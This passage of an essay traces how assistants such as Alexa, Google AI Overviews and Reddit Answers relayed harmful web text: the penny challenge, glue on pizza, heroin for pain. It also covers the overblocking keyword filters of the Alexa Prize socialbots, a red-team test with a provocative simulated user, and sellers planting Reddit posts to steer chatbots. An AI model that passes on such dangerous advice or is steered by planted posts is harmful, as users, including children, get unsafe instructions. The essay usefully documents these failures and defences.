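Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, told Dastin that Amazon could not anticipate every problem because what people find offensive changes over time. The 2018 classifier was vulnerable to such changes because it learned from an archive of Reddit comments released in 2015. Khatri and colleagues pointed out that Amazon could collect new comments continuously instead, though it would still have to retrain the classifier on them. "We are mostly reacting at this stage," Prasad said, but he insisted that this was progress on the year before. The improved classifier partly supports his claim, but Amazon published no count of offensive replies for either year, so outsiders cannot tell whether customers heard fewer of them.

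## Later assistants and text taken from the web, 2019–2026

By the fourth contest, in 2021, Amazon required the student bots to avoid whole subjects as well as offensive language. *CASPR* (Basu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the report on the University of Texas at Dallas entry, lists the subjects as alcohol, disability, finance, law, emergencies, medicine, politics, psychology, religion, sex, society and violence. The team listed banned phrases for these categories. "Kill your foster parents" clearly belongs under violence, and a list for that category would very likely have included "kill".

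The new list blocked far too much. Users became frustrated when the bot refused to continue a conversation because they had mentioned James Bond, since the list blocked "bond" as a financial term. Most of the team's work on filtering therefore went into loosening it. The students read recorded conversations and exempted phrases such as "share", "oh my god" and "Chinese food". They also made the program treat a recognised name as a single unit, so that the "Bond" in "James Bond" no longer matched. The same method would let a bot that bans "kill" discuss *Kill Bill* if it recognised the title, but the team's software found only 63 percent of film titles in a public test set.

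Another exemption, for factual questions, looks riskier. The students trained a model to recognise these questions and counted them all as harmless, so a child's question about which berries are poisonous would presumably have got through.

The bot still used some text from the web. The team collected 272 clean children's jokes by hand, all in question-and-answer form, and the bot told one when a user had been offensive several times in a row. Basu and colleagues chose jokes that needed no particular context, so they kept their meaning outside the web pages they came from.

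### The last rounds of the contest

Under Amazon's rules for the fifth contest, in 2022–23, teams had to clear controversial content with the company in advance, and a bot had to pass a certification test before even Amazon's employees could talk to it. The test covered how the bot handled sensitive and inappropriate subjects, according to *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, Amazon's paper on that round (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023). Amazon also supplied an updated filter that combined a neural classifier with the keyword list, which had previously been used on its own.

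All nine teams now used large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions. In earlier rounds, competitive teams had scripted common topics by hand and used generated text mainly as a fallback. The 2023 winner, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, used an open model called Vicuna to generate most of its replies.

That reduced the danger of reading out a stranger's post, but the models could produce nasty replies of their own. The Czech team had a language model play a badly behaved user and passed its remarks to several conversational models, including DialoGPT, which Microsoft had trained on Reddit exchanges. Safety classifiers flagged between 10 and 20 percent of the replies. About a third of those flags were wrong, so roughly 7 to 13 percent of the replies were actually unsafe. The rate would have been lower in ordinary conversation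 because the simulated user was deliberately provocative. The team then added a rule-based check to the classifier, and the combined filter did significantly better.

Stanford's student team had a language model write parts of conversations in advance and stored them in a map with more than 2,000 points, so people could read and correct them before any customer heard them. The map resembles the Fantom team's from 2018, except that a model wrote the text instead of paid writers. Conversations that reached the most general machine-written points had an average rating of 3.59, compared with 3.24 for the rest. Some of that gap may exist because people who were enjoying themselves talked for longer and so reached more of the map.

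Socialbots usually responded to a bad subject by changing it, but the Technical University of Madrid's team thought a user who heard "I'm not comfortable talking about that" might feel ignored and leave. The students built a component that invited users to explain their opinions without the bot giving its own. Where the component applied, the average rating was 3.33 with it and 2.95 without it.

Amazon announced that no team won the $1 million grant in 2023. To win it, a bot needed at least 4 out of 5 from the judges, who also had to find at least two-thirds of their conversations with it good enough for the full 20 minutes.

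The socialbot final on 2 August 2023 appears to have been the last. Czech Technical University (2025), which had entered every round, describes the Amazon Nova AI Challenge as the same competition under a new name, but the task is different. Five student teams build models that write secure computer code, and five others attack those models with automated methods to find failures, which Echo customers had partly done for the socialbots. The first tournament began in January 2025, with its final round set for June. Amazon's rules for the next edition again specified coding assistants.

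### The penny challenge

Ordinary Alexa also took answers from the web, and in December 2021 it made much the same mistake as the student bots. A ten-year-old girl in the United States had been doing exercises from a PE teacher's YouTube video and asked the family's Echo for a challenge. Alexa told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a coin to the exposed prongs, which can cause electric shocks and fires. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, shouted "No, Alexa, no!" and described the exchange on Twitter. She said her daughter was "too smart to do something like that", according to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny* (2021).

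The text came from an article on Our Community Now, a Colorado website, that warned parents about the stunt. Arab News compared the article with what Alexa had read out. The headline began "Watch Out, Parents", and the passage Alexa used started with "The challenge is simple". Alexa stopped just before a sentence describing the sparks, which was followed by "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!" in brackets.

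The passage contained the girl's word "challenge" and explained what to do, so it looked like an excellent answer. Our Community Now complained that Alexa had taken the description "without proper context of the situation", as quoted in The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge*. Reddit's users had meant some of their worst lines as jokes, but this writer had meant to discourage the challenge that Alexa suggested to the child.

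The transcript in *Incident 160*, from the AI Incident Database's public collection of reports about AI failures, begins with Alexa saying that it had found something on the web and naming the site. Naming the source can help an adult who knows the site or can open the page and read on, but it does very little for a child listening to a smart speaker.

Amazon told the BBC that it had acted as soon as it learned of the error and had updated Alexa to stop it from recommending such activities. This was a clearer admission than anything Amazon said about the foster-parents remark, perhaps because Livdahl had published the exchange and the source page was easy to find. Amazon did not explain how the update worked. Blocking one answer is simple, but many articles warn people about dangerous acts, and they have to describe those acts to do so.

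Amazon's customers also supplied some of Alexa's answers. Amazon's Answers programme let anyone submit a reply to a question Alexa could not answer, and replies with better ratings were more likely to reach other users. The Independent reports that in 2019 the technology site VentureBeat found inaccurate answers and company advertising among the replies. Reddit's votes had similarly failed to screen out the line about Santa Claus.

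### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, short answers written by a language model that appear with search results, to all its users in the United States. One suggested fix for cheese sliding off pizza was to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" (quoted in Roytburg, 2024, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*). The idea came from an old joke on Reddit. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reports that some of the odd answers came from spoof comments about ten years old.

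In *AI Overviews*, Google refers to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums" and gives the glue as an example, but does not name Reddit. The feature combines retrieval with generation. Google says its search system finds pages that seem relevant and reliable, and the language model writes an answer that those pages support, with links. It argues that this design generally keeps the model from making things up, and that errors usually come from misreading a query, misreading the language of a page or having few good pages to draw on.

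The glue answer fits that account, because a page did support it and the model had apparently taken the page at face value. The rewriting may have made matters worse. A bot that reads out a joke word for word keeps the joker's tone, which sometimes gives the joke away, while a summary turns it into plain advice.

Another answer recommended eating rocks. Hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat or written about it seriously, so the search system had little to choose from. It found a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website. Roytburg says the article apparently came from the Onion. Most readers would have known from the Onion's name that it was a joke, but Google's system found it on a different site.

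Google made more than a dozen changes. It limited the use of satire and humour, and of users' posts that might produce misleading advice, and got better at detecting nonsensical questions that should not receive an overview. Filtering by source had also seemed the more dependable method when Carnegie Mellon's students tried it in 2018.

Roytburg cites a report in The Verge that a question about how much glue to put on pizza still produced the same advice, this time with a link to a Business Insider article about the original blunder. A rule against forum jokes would not have caught this, because the article was journalism. Fortune's reporters tried similar searches by 12 June, and no overview appeared.

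Google also said it had found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That low rate covers only answers that broke Google's rules on harmful or obscene content, not answers that were wrong or silly. Because it counts unique queries rather than users, a bad answer to a popular question could reach thousands of people and count only once.

### Reddit's own assistant

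Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI assistant, replies to questions with material from users' posts. Reddit has the full threads, but the assistant has still given potentially dangerous medical advice. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reports that a user noticed its suggestions in October 2025 while reading a forum for family doctors in Reddit's app. It suggested that people with chronic pain stop their prescriptions and take high doses of kratom, an unregulated plant product that is illegal in some US states. The user then asked about other medical matters. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* reports that the assistant suggested heroin for chronic pain and gave potentially dangerous advice on fever in newborns, mixed in with some correct steps.

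Reddit's chatbot cited a user's post when it suggested heroin as a treatment. Gamereactor's *Reddit's AI chatbot suggests users try heroin* quotes the post: "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances." The quotation leaves out what "those instances" refers to. The user seems to have been sincere, so a filter for jokes and satire would not have caught the post. In the Czech team's test, by contrast, the models composed the hostile replies themselves, so there was no post to trace.

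Reddit's volunteer forum moderators complained that they could not turn the feature off or flag dangerous answers. Reddit told 404 Media that it had updated the assistant in response to some of the moderators' concerns. A Reddit administrator described the changes as affecting "where Answers appears", according to Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025). Moving bad advice away from a doctors' forum makes it less visible and less likely to seem endorsed by doctors, but does not improve it. The Family Medicine forum kept a notice at the top of its page urging users to disregard anything the assistant told them.

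The posts that the 2017 bots repeated had been written for people to read, but newer posts may be written for chatbots. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported complaints from the moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking, the attempt to improve one's own body with drugs and gadgets. They said that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were secretly flooding the forum with posts for chatbots to pick up. Reddit is an attractive target because Google's AI Overviews cited it more than any other site between August 2024 and June 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*.

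People have long manipulated search results. In 2005 a Google search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's official biography first, because pranksters had linked to it with those words. Anyone who clicked could see that the page was a biography. A planted post is harder to recognise, because its author writes it to sound like an ordinary customer and a chatbot then turns it into a recommendation.

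### Harmful text in training data

Filtering sources does not settle what a model should learn from, and two papers from 2025 seem at first to give opposite advice on that question.

*Safety Pretraining*, by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, recommends dealing with harmful web text before the model learns from it. The researchers trained a classifier to separate safe text from unsafe, and had a language model rewrite unsafe passages to present their subjects more responsibly. They also added examples of refusals with reasons, and marked harmful passages with a special tag so that the finished model could be steered away from similar writing. On standard safety tests, the share of attacks that drew out harmful answers fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, with no loss of general ability.

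*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Kenneth Li and colleagues, reports an advantage in keeping some toxic text in training data. The researchers trained versions of a small language model on ordinary web pages mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. More 4chan text made the models more toxic before any correction, but it also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which the researchers could suppress while the model was writing. With about 10 percent 4chan text, the corrected model was less toxic than one trained only on the cleaner pages, and it kept more of its general ability.

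The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Maini and colleagues also train their model on harmful material, but rewrite or label it, which restores some of the context that a scraped post has lost. Li and colleagues' result depends on the later correction, and a developer who added 4chan text but skipped that step would have a nastier model. Both groups worked with small models, so the best proportions may differ for the much larger ones behind commercial assistants.

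Neither method would reliably have prevented the glue answer, because the joke came from a search run when the user asked the question, after the model had been trained. Better training might help a model recognise jokes, but it would still have to recognise them in whatever pages the search returns.

### Alexa+

In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa that uses large language models. It said the assistant would get current information from established news organisations, including the Associated Press. That should make it less dependent on forums for news, but people also ask speakers about things no news agency covers, such as what to do on a rainy afternoon.

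Assistants also have to read reputable sources to the end. The BBC's report on the penny challenge contains the full instruction about the charger and the coin, and an assistant that repeated only that sentence would give a child the same dangerous advice.
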